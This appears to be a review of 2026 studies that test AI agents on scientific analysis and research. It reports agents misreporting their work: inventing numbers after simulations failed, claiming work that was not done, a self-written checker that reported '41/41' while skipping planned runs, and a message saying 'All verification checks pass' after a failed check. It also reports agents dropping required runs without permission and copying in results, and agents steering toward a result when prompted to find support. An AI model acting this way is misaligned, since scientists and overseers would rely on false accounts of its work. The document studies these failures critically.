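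The error bars account for, among other things, random variation in which collisions the detector recorded. All three runs used the same data, so their answers should be closer together than the error bars suggest, unless the agents selected very different collisions. The comparison therefore doesn't establish either that the models agree or that Fable 5 did worse.

One run per model also cannot show whether a difference in results comes from the model or from chance. In the Opus 4.8 run, a single change to the treatment of one background moved the value from 0.34 to 1.20. A second Opus run without this change might have ended near 0.34, and a second Fable run might have come out positive. Moreno and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat the runs and call the comparison only a hint.

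### The same agent, run three times

Zhang and Branson (2026) did repeat their runs in *Neurodata Without Boredom*. They gave agents the recordings, analysis code and paper from each of eight published studies of mouse brains. The agents had to convert the recordings into a common format so that a simple program called a decoder could learn to predict from the neurons' activity what the mouse was doing or seeing. Neuroscientists do this tedious conversion whenever they reuse another lab's data. It involves many small decisions, such as which neurons are good enough to keep and what an unclear column name means.

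Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4 each did every conversion three times, for a total of 48 runs. Two human evaluators graded 1,236 decisions against solutions the researchers had written by hand.

Every run finished and produced usable files, but only 11 of the 48 matched the reference on all the automatic measures, five by Claude Code and six by Codex. That count slightly understates the agents' success, because some mismatches were valid alternatives. Complete success was still rare because each run involved about 26 decisions, and the first human evaluator accepted 87% of decisions overall. If errors occurred independently, a run would get every decision right about 3% of the time (0.87²⁶ ≈ 0.03).

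Few of the errors were programming failures. Zhang and Branson sorted most of them into five classes:

- Filtering: the agent kept or dropped the wrong trials, neurons or sessions.
- Time resolution: it sliced time too coarsely or too finely, or misaligned two recordings.
- Processing: it used the wrong procedure to derive a variable from the raw data.
- Assumptions: it assumed something about the data without checking.
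- Variable names: it guessed a meaning from a misleading name.

The same agent's best and worst grades across its three runs differed by at least one step on a five-step scale for more than 20% of the decisions, and by three steps, such as from "match" to "incorrect", for about 5%. Some of this variation may come from inconsistent grading, since the second evaluator flagged only 60% of the decisions that the first had flagged.

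The converted files also varied. In one dataset, the reference solution had a median of 265 time points per trial. Two of the Claude Code runs came within 4% of that, but the third had about 12, which blurred away much of the neural activity. The decoder still predicted four of the five variables better from these coarse data than from the reference. Anyone judging that run by its decoder score would have thought it the best of the three, but anyone comparing it with the other two would have wondered why its file was so much smaller.

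Agents did better with newer models and a revised prompt. With Opus 5 and the revised prompt, they got 91% of the decisions right on average, as scored by other agents that had the reference solutions. Some runs still contained errors, which is unsurprising because the same calculation gives only a 9% chance of a flawless run at 91% accuracy. Zhang and Branson had revised the prompt after seeing how agents failed on these eight datasets, so the improvement may be smaller on new ones.

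Simulated data make it easier to measure variation between runs. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), each agent analysed each dataset three times, deciding each time whether financial returns were predictable. The table gives the share of datasets on which an agent reached the same verdict all three times, first when the returns were unpredictable and then when 1% of their variation was predictable.

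| Model | All three agree, unpredictable | All three agree, 1% predictable | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | 80% | 85% | 12% |
| Sol | 85% | 70% | 15% |
| Terra | 70% | 70% | 20% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45% | 15% | 47% |

The last column follows from the other two. When three yes-or-no verdicts are not unanimous, they split two to one, so two of the three possible pairs disagree. The study reports this figure for the first three models, and the value for Qwen3-32B comes from the same calculation. Each condition had only 20 datasets, so the gap between 80% and 85% is a single dataset. Still, if a scientist had run one of the three better models twice, the second verdict would have had a 12–20% chance of contradicting the first.

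Runs of the same analysis can differ before any data is analyzed. In *Discovering Models for Experimental Quantum Systems with Agentic AI* (2026), an agent wrote 30 research plans from the same document. The plans shared a core of candidate models and analysis steps, and nearly all included some method for estimating uncertainty and comparing models. But they specified different algorithms. The agent had found different papers each time, which may be part of the reason.

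### Many analysts, one dataset

Human analysts disagree too. In a 2018 study, 29 teams used the same football data to test whether referees gave more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. In later projects, 73 teams disagreed even about the direction of an effect in social policy, and the spread among 164 finance teams' estimates was about as large as the statistical uncertainty within a single analysis. Most of the differences came from reasonable choices, such as which other variables to adjust for. Such projects are rare because they take months or years to organise.

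Comparing many analyses of the same data is cheap with agents. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran 4,946 analyses of three datasets: the football data, a trial of programmers working with and without AI, and American election surveys. The analysts were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen3 models. Each received a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, so they could not disagree merely because they measured different things. Another copy of Sonnet 4.5 audited every transcript, and 67% of the runs passed.

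The runs that passed still disagreed widely. The survey question was whether people who watch more television news hold policy positions that fit their ideology more closely, and estimates ranged from negative to positive. *ForkSCOPE* (2026), a later study of analytic choices, describes the spread among AI analysts as comparable to that in the human projects.

Bertran and colleagues also tested whether the wording of the request changed the findings, using five versions. One was neutral, and two others described the hypothesis as plausible or implausible. A fourth told the agent to look for analyses that supported the hypothesis within conventional practice, and a fifth openly encouraged it to keep trying until it found support. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was higher with the fifth version than with the "implausible" one, by 34 percentage points on the survey data and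 66 on the programming trial. Just calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made a modest difference. This resembles the human studies, in which analysts' stated beliefs were not strongly associated with their results.

The audit removed more than half of the runs that had looked for support, compared with 21–23% of the others, but the remaining runs still leaned towards the requested answer. Choosing among sound analyses can bias the result. Suppose there are ten defensible ways to analyse a dataset, and three of them support the hypothesis. An analyst who picks one at random finds support 30% of the time. An analyst who tries five and reports a supportive one if there is any finds support 92% of the time, because only 21 of the 252 possible sets of five contain none. Both report a defensible analysis, and only the number of attempts reveals the second analyst's selection, so Bertran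 and colleagues want scientists to publish their prompts and the range of results alongside the code and data.

Agents' prior beliefs may affect their conclusions more than the modest effect in that study suggests. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) gave agents personas with opposing prior beliefs on questions from political science, public health, psychology and biology. The agents often reached opposing conclusions from the same data. Scientists who want a fair test should probably leave the expected answer out of the prompt.

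Repetition is particularly useful for finding gaps in the instructions. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) describes a pilot study in which 150 Claude Code agents tested six hypotheses about market quality, using ten years of trading data for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. The agents chose different methods, although one might expect models trained to give the best answer to settle on one. Their disagreements came mainly from a few choices. In some cases a single choice explained nearly all the variation, and agents that made the same choice got similar results. A scientist who discovers this can specify the choice in the instructions or report the result both ways. Random slips instead produce occasional odd results that no particular choice explains.

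*ForkSCOPE* reports that about a third of 1,120 analytic decisions recovered from agents' work in research by Bertran and others fell outside the researchers' prepared categories. In one example, a decision outside those categories changed the conclusion.

### Errors that every run repeats

A simple model shows what repetition can't do. Write the result of run *i* as

yᵢ = θ + b + eᵢ

where θ is the true value, b is an error that every run makes, and eᵢ is an error that varies from run to run. Averaging n runs shrinks the varying part by a factor of about √n, provided the runs vary independently. It leaves b untouched, and because b is the same in every run, it adds nothing to the spread. Runs that agree perfectly may all be wrong by b.

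Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, found such errors in clinical data. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on public records of 7,802 eyes that Moorfields Eye Hospital in London had treated for a form of macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. The 27 runs covered three products (Chat, Code and Cowork) and three levels of instruction, with three runs of each combination. At the first level the agent only proposed research questions, at the second it planned and ran an analysis from stated aims, and at the third it followed the investigators' plan. The researchers compared its results with those of the published study.

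Some results were both stable and correct. Every completed analysis put the median time to reach good vision at 2.03 or 2.04 years. But when the agent was given only the aims, all six Chat and Code runs included 5,794 eyes in the first analysis, while the published study included 5,978. All six left out 184 eyes because they used a strict inequality at a cut-off. One of the three Cowork runs left out the same eyes. A clinician who ran the analysis three times in Code would have got the same wrong number each time.

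The investigators' plan fixed this in seven of the eight finished runs, but another shared error appeared. In the plan, the investigators told the agent to leave the number of injections out of the statistical model and explained why. Every run that split each eye's history into separate time intervals included it anyway. In the published study, every five extra letters a patient could read on an eye chart was associated with a 43% higher rate of reaching good vision (hazard ratio 1.434). The error affected this result unevenly. Four of the eight finished runs gave values 12–15% lower, and the other four came within 1%. A researcher who kept only the runs that matched the published figure could still have kept the error.

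Some disagreements were harmless. Several runs that had worked from aims alone gave a hazard ratio of 1.075 per letter, whereas 1.434 is the ratio per five letters. The two nearly agree, since 1.075⁵ is about 1.44.

Using a different model can expose an error that one model always makes, but it doesn't always. Zhang and Branson's neuron counts include examples of both outcomes. Each figure below is the number of neurons in a converted file divided by the number in the reference solution.

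| Source of the recordings | Claude Code, three runs | Codex, three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang 2025 | 7.39, 6.68, 8.22 | 1.01, 1.01, 1.01 |
| Zhong 2025 | 1.14, 1.00, 1.14 | 0.07, 0.09, 0.03 |
| Hasnain 2024 | 1.26, 1.26, 1.26 | 1.26, 0.27, 1.26 |

In the first two rows, one agent is far from the reference in all three runs, and running the other agent would immediately reveal the problem. In the last row, five of the six runs agree on a count 26% above the reference, and the sixth is even further off. A majority vote would have chosen the wrong count. Schwartz had the same problem when Claude, GPT and Gemini all missed the same terms in his calculation.

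Even when agents' results agree with a published one, both analyses may contain the same error. When Wu and colleagues tested the original eye study's model, they found that several variables violated its assumption that hazard ratios stay constant over time. The original code also ignored which records belonged to the same patient. The agents had not seen that code, but in their initial runs they also ignored which records belonged together and never tested the assumption about hazard ratios. When explicitly told to run diagnostics in a follow-up, the agents did the requested check for predictors that overlap too much in 17 of 18 runs.

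## Benchmarks with known answers

Agents' accuracy on benchmarks depends heavily on the kind of task. In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra in Codex solved 49 of the 50 research calculations in *TheoPhysEval*. Two months earlier, *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models whole biology studies to reanalyse, and the best model reproduced 48% of the requested results. Part of the gap comes from the models, since the newest that *BixBench3* tested were GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and the rest must come from the tasks and the scoring.

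### Calculations that take an expert a day

Many of the physicists who contributed to *TheoPhysEval* took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed it so that the published answer no longer helped. One problem concerns a black hole in four dimensions, and a published paper treats the five-dimensional version. The agent has to find the paper, adapt its equations and solve them numerically. The problem took an author of the earlier paper about a day. The grading uses only the final numbers, which are too specific to guess.

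Astra's answers cost less than $3 each on average. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 problems, Gemini 3.8 Flash 34, and the open-weight models DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM 5.3 solved 27 and 21. Each agent ran only once, so a gap of a few problems could be due to chance. Some errors resemble Schwartz's borrowed factorization formula. On the black-hole problem, Gemini and GLM applied the five-dimensional formulas unchanged. On another problem, Opus made a subtler mistake of the same type by taking its starting data from a related paper, although the prompt specified different data.

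On this set, the experts' first solutions contained more errors than Astra's. Several of Astra's answers looked wrong at first, but when the experts rechecked them, they found that Astra was right each time and that their own solutions contained subtle errors. Astra's one remaining failure was a problem that no model solved. It asks for an equation that would produce a given curve, and its solution requires a loose reading of the question.

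### A study from raw data

Each of the 20 tasks in BixBench3 starts from a published study. The agent receives the research question, the raw data, instructions about which tools and settings to use, and a list of files to produce. In one task, the agent uses sequencing reads from normal and mutant worms to work out which genes and small RNAs change in the mutants, then combines the two analyses. The raw data average 67 gigabytes per task, and the 20 tasks ask for 138 result files in total. An average attempt took 6.8 hours, used 102 million tokens and cost $43, and the longest reached the 24-hour limit.

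A program compares each file with the published one. For a table of gene counts, it multiplies three scores between 0 and 1: how well the agent recovered the list of genes, how well it recovered the list of samples, and how closely the numbers agree. A product of at least 0.80 passes. This is stricter than requiring 0.80 on each score, because three equal scores must each be about 0.93 to pass (0.93³ ≈ 0.804, but 0.92³ ≈ 0.779).

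Koch and colleagues chose the 0.80 limit after experts rated 25 files made by one model. Those that kept the main biological meaning scored 0.80 on average. A limit set at the average will presumably fail some files that the experts would have accepted, so the best model's 48% may be somewhat low. Formatting also affects the scores. Claude Opus 5 renamed some columns, which the program treated as missing, and this helped pull its score down to 0.41. Without the three tasks on which it broke the format, it came within 0.003 of GPT-5.6 Sol, the top model. A scientist could fix a column name in a minute, but the wrong name might break an automated next step.

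The top scores were 0.48 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.47 for Kimi K3, and 0.46 for both GLM 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8. Twenty tasks are too few to rank models this close together. GLM 5.2 nearly matched the best model here, even though the newer GLM 5.3 solved fewer than half as many physics problems as Astra. This suggests that calculation skill is not the main limit on agents' performance in these studies.

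Data volume is one obstacle for agents, which averaged 0.36 on tasks with less than 100 gigabytes of raw data and 0.10 on larger ones. A second model used the records of each attempt to label what had gone wrong. Stopping early was about twice as common in the lowest-scoring attempts as in all attempts, and retrying the same failing command was 2.2 times as common. Choosing the wrong settings for the right method was less common in the lowest-scoring attempts, probably because an agent has to get fairly far before it can make that mistake.

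### One request at a time

Scientists often hand an analysis to an AI agent in stages. *OmicsBench* (Shaked and Nagisetty, 2026) imitates this with 97 tasks split into 662 requests. The agent receives the requests one at a time in a single session and has 30 minutes for each. Many requests depend on earlier answers.

One task concerns an unusual type of kidney cell. The agent must first list the 15 genes whose activity rises most in these cells and the 15 whose activity falls most, using a specified statistical test, cut-offs and ranking formula. In later requests, it must determine whether four named genes become more or less active as ordinary cells turn into the unusual type, which regulatory proteins switch on or off, and whether the accessibility of the DNA around the four genes changes to match.

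The benchmark gives partial credit for answers. Of the 12 models, Claude Opus 5 had the highest average score, 0.57, and Grok 4.3 had the lowest, 0.43. In a second mode, the agent learned when an answer had scored below 0.7 and could try up to twice more, which raised Opus 5's average to 0.67. This gain overstates how well agents use feedback. The benchmark keeps the best of the three attempts, so lucky variation also raises the score. Shaked and Nagisetty also saw agents guess one option after another on multiple-choice requests.

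Partial credit raises the average scores, making the agents' work look better than it is. Excluding multiple-choice requests, agents scored at least 0.7 on only 15–24% of requests at the first attempt, depending on the model and harness, and on 22–34% with three attempts.

To find out how agents failed, Shaked and Nagisetty had Opus 5 describe each failed attempt on a sample of 150 requests, then used a program to group similar descriptions. The groups covered 42% of the failures, and most of the others were one-offs. The table leaves out Grok 4.3, which failed differently.

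| What the agent did | Example | Share of grouped failures |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted too many results | Took the same number of top genes from every group, when the request was for the few that set each group apart | 37–55% |
| Used its own criterion | Tested only a list of candidate genes that it had written itself | 22–34% |
| Substituted another procedure | Did not correct its p-values for the number of tests | 10–16% |
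| Used prior knowledge in place of the data | Wrote the textbook answer without opening the files | 3–15% |
| Submitted too few results | Filtered two datasets so strictly that they had almost no genes in common | 4–12% |

These are mostly errors of judgment in code that runs. If an agent tests 20,000 genes, none of which really differs, and leaves the p-values uncorrected, about 1,000 genes will still have a p-value below 0.05. The output is a long list of false positives that looks like a normal result, with real gene names and statistics.

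Cruder failures were concentrated in Grok 4.3. Half of its grouped failures were answers written from memory, compared with at most 7% for any other model. When Opus 5 labelled the same attempts from a fixed list of failure types, synthetic or placeholder output made up 20% of Grok 4.3's labels and at most 7% of any other model's.

Any substitution in the table would be a silent deviation if the agent did not mention it, but Shaked and Nagisetty do not report how often agents mentioned them. They also did not check the labels against human judgment, and Opus 5 was itself one of the models tested. Some of the "too many results" failures may also come from requests that did not make clear how many results were wanted.

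### The right shape and the wrong total

*Collider-Bench* (Faroughy, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could reproduce predictions from searches for new particles at the Large Hadron Collider. In each of ten tasks, the agent has two and a half hours to read a published search, simulate the hypothetical particle with public software, apply the paper's cuts and predict how many collisions will fall into each bin of a histogram. *Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics* calls for systematic tests of this kind across many past analyses.

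The error compares the predicted counts ŷ with the reference counts y:

d = √( Σ(ŷ − y)² / Σy² )

The error d is 0 for a perfect prediction and 1 for either a histogram full of zeros or a prediction that is exactly double the true value in every bin. An agent passed a task if its error was below 0.33, the worst result of a physicist who had done the same tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 as an assistant. No agent reliably matched this supervised work. With errors averaged over three runs, GPT-5.5 passed three of the ten tasks, and Opus 4.7 working alone passed two.

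In the supervised runs, the final counts were compared with the reference values, and the physicist judged what had caused any discrepancy. The agents working alone never saw those values, so some of the physicist's advantage may have come from knowing that something was wrong. The models tested are also several releases old.

Most of the trouble was in the overall scale. The predicted count in a bin is a product:

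count = size of dataset × production rate × probability of the relevant decay × fraction that passes the cuts

The first three factors are the same in every bin, so a mistake in one of them changes the height of the histogram but not its shape. On one task, Opus 4.7 had an average error of 0.04 in the shape but 11.3 in the counts, so it predicted roughly 12 times the correct number of collisions. Someone who scaled the two curves to the same height before comparing them would have seen excellent agreement.

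Faroughy and colleagues also had a model read the records of 364 runs to check where the numbers had come from. It judged 6% of the submissions to be fabricated, for instance because the agent had made up values after its simulation failed. Most of these came from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and almost none came from GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7. Numbers from a real simulation can pass this check even if the simulation is flawed. In one run that passed, Opus 4.7 found that its simulation was treating an invisible particle as visible, and it corrected the code. The corrected simulation did not finish in time, so the agent submitted counts from the broken version.

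### How errors accumulate

Long analyses offer more chances to go wrong. Suppose that an analysis has n steps, that each is right with probability p, that errors are independent, that nobody catches them, and that a single error spoils the result. The probability that the whole analysis is right is then pⁿ. For 100 steps:

- at p = 0.99, it is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%;
- at p = 0.999, it is 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90%.

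By the same formula, an agent that gets 98% of day-long calculations right, as Astra did, would finish a chain of 50 without an error about 36% of the time.

Under these assumptions, if a checker catches nine errors in ten and the agent fixes them correctly, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of a correct result rises from 37% to 90%. The agent would then do as well as one that makes a tenth as many errors and has no checker.

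Real errors are not independent, though. In *TheoPhysEval*, a sign error that GLM 5.3 made early in a set of linked problems carried through to the later ones, causing several wrong answers that needed only one correction. Agents also repeat their habits, so one that takes a fixed number of top genes from one group will probably do the same for every other group. In *OmicsBench*, a task's three runs had similar scores, which fits consistent habits better than random slips.

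Dependence matters most for the checker. Suppose that half of the agent's errors come from a misunderstanding that the checker shares, and that the checker misses all of these but catches nine in ten of the others. Then 0.55% of the steps remain wrong, and the chance that all 100 steps are correct is 0.9945¹⁰⁰ ≈ 58%, rather than 90%. A test that used only random slips would not reveal this problem, because the checker would still catch nine in ten of them.

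Some early errors also don't affect later results. Koch and colleagues sorted the 138 biology results by how many steps they were from the raw data. Averaged over all models, agents reproduced 30% of the results one step away, 44% two steps away and 24% three or more steps away. If every early error spoiled all later results, agents would probably not have reproduced a higher share at two steps than at one. One possible reason is that small errors in the underlying counts don't always alter a list of the genes that changed most. But the three groups also contain different kinds of result, so distance may not explain either the rise or the fall.

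A long chain of stages can't be the main reason for the poor scores, because agents failed on 70% of the results that came directly from the raw data. In OmicsBench, scores fell by 0.06 to 0.12 between the first request and the second, much less than the gap to a perfect score. But a single stage can contain dozens of decisions (the neuroscience conversions had about 26 each), so errors may accumulate before the agent finishes the first file. The kind of decision also matters, since a physics problem usually has one right answer, while a biology request can depend on many small conventions that the agent has to follow exactly.

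### Incomplete data that look complete

Errors can also arise before the agent has made any decision. Agents often reach a scientific database through both its programming interface and a wrapper that passes on the agent's request and returns some of the response. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) reports an audit of 15 databases through ToolUniverse, a collection of such wrappers. The audit looked for silent failures, in which a request appears to succeed but the response is insufficient for the task and nothing warns the agent or the user.

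The researchers confirmed 91 failures in 198 test cases. The programming interface caused 52 of them and the wrapper caused 25. Misreadings by the agent were much less common. The researchers designed the tests around faults they already suspected from the documentation, so 91 out of 198 is not a general failure rate. The agent ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, a small model, and a stronger one might notice more of these failures.

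The Electron Microscopy Data Bank, for example, has more than 61,000 entries, but a search through the wrapper returns at most 1,000. The agent receives a valid list and describes it as "the records". If a later step calculates the share of structures with some property, it will use only the entries that came first, and the final report may present the result as a fact about the whole database. Singh and colleagues call this silent amplification. Their agent generally reported obvious failures, such as a refused login, but often didn't mention that results had probably been cut short.

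Other losses affect the meaning of the data. ChIP-Atlas, a database of proteins that bind to DNA, files a chemically modified form of the protein SMAD3 under plain SMAD3, so an agent can't tell which form an experiment measured. Expression Atlas's programming interface returns gene activity without units. Sometimes the data arrive intact but the agent misreads them. It mistook a ChIP-Atlas score of 500 for a raw count. The score is −10 log₁₀(q), where q measures statistical significance, so 500 means q = 10⁻⁵⁰.

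Rerunning the analysis would not reveal a truncated list, nor would switching to another model that uses the same wrapper. The code would pass its tests because it correctly handles the 1,000 records it receives. A scientist could catch the problem by comparing the number of entries the agent received with a total looked up separately. The biology benchmarks hardly test for this, because they supply the main data as files.

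### What the answer keys leave out

BixBench3 prescribes the methods because an agent that chose a different but valid one could produce results that don't match the published files. A high score would therefore show that an agent can carry out a plan, but not whether it can make one. *TheoPhysEval* points out that a concrete calculation comes late in research, after someone has chosen a theory, asked a good question about it and turned the question into something that can be calculated. It also reports from experience that agents are poor at replacing a problem that is too hard with an easier one that is just as interesting. A test with a known answer also can't show whether an agent would falsely claim to have solved an open problem.

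Goals in real projects are often vague, and people clarify them by talking. OmicsBench tells agents not to ask for clarification and to choose the most reasonable reading themselves. That makes the grading consistent, but it means agents fail some tasks that a scientist could have clarified in a sentence. Shaked and Nagisetty suggest adding a simulated user who answers questions and asks for revisions, although the answers would have to be accurate and the results would no longer be fully repeatable.

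Almost all of these scores come from agents working without human help. The physicists expect ordinary feedback to substantially improve even the weakest agents on their problems. Collider-Bench offers some support for this, since the physicist there checked plausibility and settled conventions while the agent wrote most of the code. None of the four benchmarks measures how much of a supervisor's time the improvement would take.

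The answer keys may be wrong. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that BixBench3 inherits any mistakes and incompletely described methods from its source papers. When a published result is wrong, an agent passes only by repeating the mistake. In the physics test, experts rechecked their own solutions when Astra disagreed with them. Doing the same for the 138 biology results would mean redoing much of the work of 20 studies.

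## Tests on open research problems, where no answer is known

Most research has no answer key, because nobody has done the work yet. For *Into the Unknown* (October 2026), Lee, Kim and colleagues instead asked scientists to list the conditions a follow-up to one of the scientists' own papers would have to meet before they would accept it. Nine agents then wrote 135 follow-up papers. None met every condition, and 114 failed a check of whether the work was honestly reported.

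### Fifteen follow-ups that nobody had written

Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, supplied 15 research directions that they believed to be unpublished. They cover quantum computing, plasma physics, chemistry, materials science and machine learning for science, and all the work can be done in code. For some, the agent has to beat an existing method, for instance by reconstructing an unknown function from fewer measurements. About half are exploratory, such as finding how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. For these, the agent also has to work out which experiment would answer the question.

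Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, and a specification that contained everything the grader would look for, so hidden criteria can't explain the agents' failures. A standing rule required every number in the paper to trace to an entry in the logs. Claude Opus 5 drafted the specifications and grading lists from the scientists' answers, and the scientists then made 112 edits.

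Agents had internet access, no time limit and, for six of the problems, eight H200 graphics processors. A loop relaunched each agent up to five times to review and improve its work. Each paper took 14 hours on average.

The conditions fall into three groups: integrity (whether the paper matches the code and logs), completeness (whether the required files and sections are present), and sufficiency (whether the work meets the scientific standard that the scientist set). A GPT-6 Astra agent graded every submission four times, and an item passed only if it passed in at least three of the four gradings.

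| Agent | Integrity items passed | Other items passed | Papers that passed integrity | Papers claiming work not done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 84% | 11 of 15 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89% | 75% | 6 of 15 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90% | 80% | 4 of 15 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 67% | 71% | 0 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65% | 60% | 0 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 65% | 52% | 0 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60% | 67% | 0 | 11 |
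| Kimi K3 | 57% | 53% | 0 | 12 |
| GLM 5.3 | 54% | 44% | 0 | 11 |

The most common integrity violation was a mismatch between the paper and its code, found in 90 papers. In 85 papers, the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 papers claimed that the agent had completed work it had not done. Only two papers, by Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, used cruder faking, presenting numbers typed into the code as if the code had calculated them.

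Only one paper, by GPT-6 Astra, was complete, and it also passed the integrity check. The most common problem, found in 128 submissions, was inadequate files or records, such as a plan timestamped before the evaluation or a log for each training run. The judge marked 83 papers as not meeting the scientist's scientific targets. The other 52 incomplete papers had no recorded fault on that point and failed for other reasons.

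### How a checker reported 41 of 41

Lee and colleagues also read the records of 64 runs by hand, looking for habits that might explain the failures. They found lenient self-verification in 58 of the runs, meaning that the agent treated a limited check as proof that it had met a broader requirement. The clearest example is a program that Claude Fable 5 wrote to confirm that its experiments were finished.

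1. The agent planned to test four families of a mathematical function called a kernel, each at two values of a setting, n_k = 6 and n_k = 7.
2. It wrote a script to launch the experiments. The script's list had 41 runs, and it included the four families only at n_k = 7.
3. It wrote a checker that took its list of expected runs from the launch script.
4. The checker looked for 41 outputs, found them all, and reported "41/41" with nothing missing.

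Checked against the plan, the result should have been 41 of 45, assuming the script left out nothing else. The checker would have caught a run that crashed, but it could not detect one that the agent had never scheduled, just as Schwartz's test with resummation switched off could not fail. The agent kept relying on the count in later reviews. A checker that read its list from the plan would have taken no more work to write.

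In 34 of the 64 runs, Lee and colleagues saw insufficient backtracking, meaning that the agent noticed an unmet requirement and reported it, or settled for a weaker solution, when it could have gone back. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol was developing a model of the forces between atoms in tantalum. Its method beat the standard method on one split of the data but did worse on the full dataset. After many attempts to improve it, the agent acknowledged that the method also needed too much data and did worse on all three other metals. It then wrote the paper and checked that its records were complete, even though it had no deadline and could have kept working.

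Claude Opus 4.8 handled a failed test less openly. It was using scaled-down plasma simulations to save computing time, and had declared beforehand that they must reproduce published values to within 0.30 on a measure of discrepancy. Two of four comparisons failed, the worst at 0.81. In its paper, the agent admits this but calls the reason "instructive enough to be worth more than the test". The agent then compared the simulations with its own model of the scaled-down setup. One of the four points still missed the limit, at 0.487, but a later message from the agent begins "All verification checks pass".

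The third habit, seen in 21 runs, was cutting the work down without permission. One project concerned quantum simulation on chips where each quantum bit connects only to its neighbours, and the specification required results from actual runs on two chip layouts. For one layout, the agent skipped the two runs that needed the most computation, arguing that their results had to match those of runs it already had. A script copied those results into the empty places. The agent's completion check covered only the other layout, and it wrote in its closing message that "nothing had to be abandoned". The agent had tested its argument on two cases that needed less computation, so the copied values may well be right, but a reader who relied on the closing message would think that all the runs had taken place.

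It is unclear how well these 64 runs represent the newest agents. Lee and colleagues say the sample covers all nine agents, but they also say they drew it from 105 submissions, which is the number seven agents would produce. The paper's list of models leaves out GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so the audit may mostly describe the older agents.

### What the zero means

A paper fails if it misses a single item, so a score of zero out of 135 is less damning than it sounds. Small failure rates compound across items, as they do across the steps of a long analysis. An author with a 98% chance of meeting each of 30 independent items would meet them all only about 55% of the time. At 84%, GPT-6 Astra's rate on the items other than integrity, the chance would be about 0.5%.

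Lee and colleagues also report results under a looser standard, where a paper passes a group of conditions if it meets 90% of the items. By that standard, Astra passed integrity on 13 of 15 papers, completeness on eight and sufficiency on four. Claude Opus 5.5 passed them on nine, four and three. The six agents at the bottom of the table still passed integrity on none, so a single missed item can't explain their failures.

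No human papers were graded the same way. Many published papers would fail some of these conditions, since few scientists archive a timestamped plan or a record of every failed attempt. Scientists who received the specification in advance would presumably meet more of the conditions, but nobody knows how many more. The test therefore shows that agents don't carry out a long written specification faithfully, but it doesn't show how far they are from a scientist given the same instructions.

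The choice of judge is also awkward, because GPT-6 Astra both graded the papers and came top. A model may overlook the kinds of mistakes it makes itself, which would favour its own papers. The researchers also tried Claude Opus 5.5 as a judge on 52 submissions. Across four gradings of each submission, Astra gave the same overall grade every time for 87% of submissions, and Opus 5.5 did so for 58%. The researchers don't report whether Opus 5.5 would have ranked the agents in the same order as Astra, which would be the simplest test for favouritism.

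To compare the judge with people, Lee and colleagues asked the original papers' authors to each criticise three agent-written follow-ups, without knowing which agent had written which. The experts made 41 criticisms about whether a paper had achieved its goal, and the judge agreed with all of them. The experts also named 133 major weaknesses. The grading lists covered 94% of these, and the judge agreed on 83% of those covered. On scientific quality and impact, agreement fell to 64%. One expert complained that a paper didn't guide the reader, a criticism that is hard to turn into an item on a grading list.

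These figures measure whether the judge finds the faults that experts find, but they don't measure whether it also reports faults that aren't there. A judge that failed every item would agree with every expert criticism. The papers in this comparison came from Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the comparison also doesn't test whether the judge is lenient towards Astra. The experts were reviewing papers, but most integrity faults become visible only when someone compares a paper with its code and logs. The hand-read runs are better evidence that the integrity problem is real, though the benchmark's own builders read them.

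Individual counts could shift a little. When Astra graded the 52 submissions four times, its verdict on integrity changed at least once for about seven of them. At most two of Astra's own four failures have a listed violation, and the others may have failed because its gradings split evenly, which counted as a fail. Each agent also wrote only one paper per problem, so the difference between Sol's six passes and Opus 5.5's four could be chance, but the gap between the top three agents and the rest is too wide to be chance.

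### Two other studies of open-ended work

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used human graders in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* In their "shadow evaluation", an agent tries to answer the central question of a paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors review its attempt as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question. In July 2026 the researchers reported on two such questions, both from papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 of model use and additional credit for graphics processors.

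The authors gave the two papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed ideas close to the authors' own. But they tested those ideas on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets, then presented inconclusive negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent.

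The agents also sent their drafts to AI reviewers, as instructed. In dozens of rounds, the agents' own review never recommended acceptance, and the AI reviewers raised many of the problems that the human authors later raised. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, they saw nearly all the same failings.

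The test covered only two questions, both about AI research. The graders knew that an agent had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the problem. But the scores are so low that only a large bias would change the conclusion.

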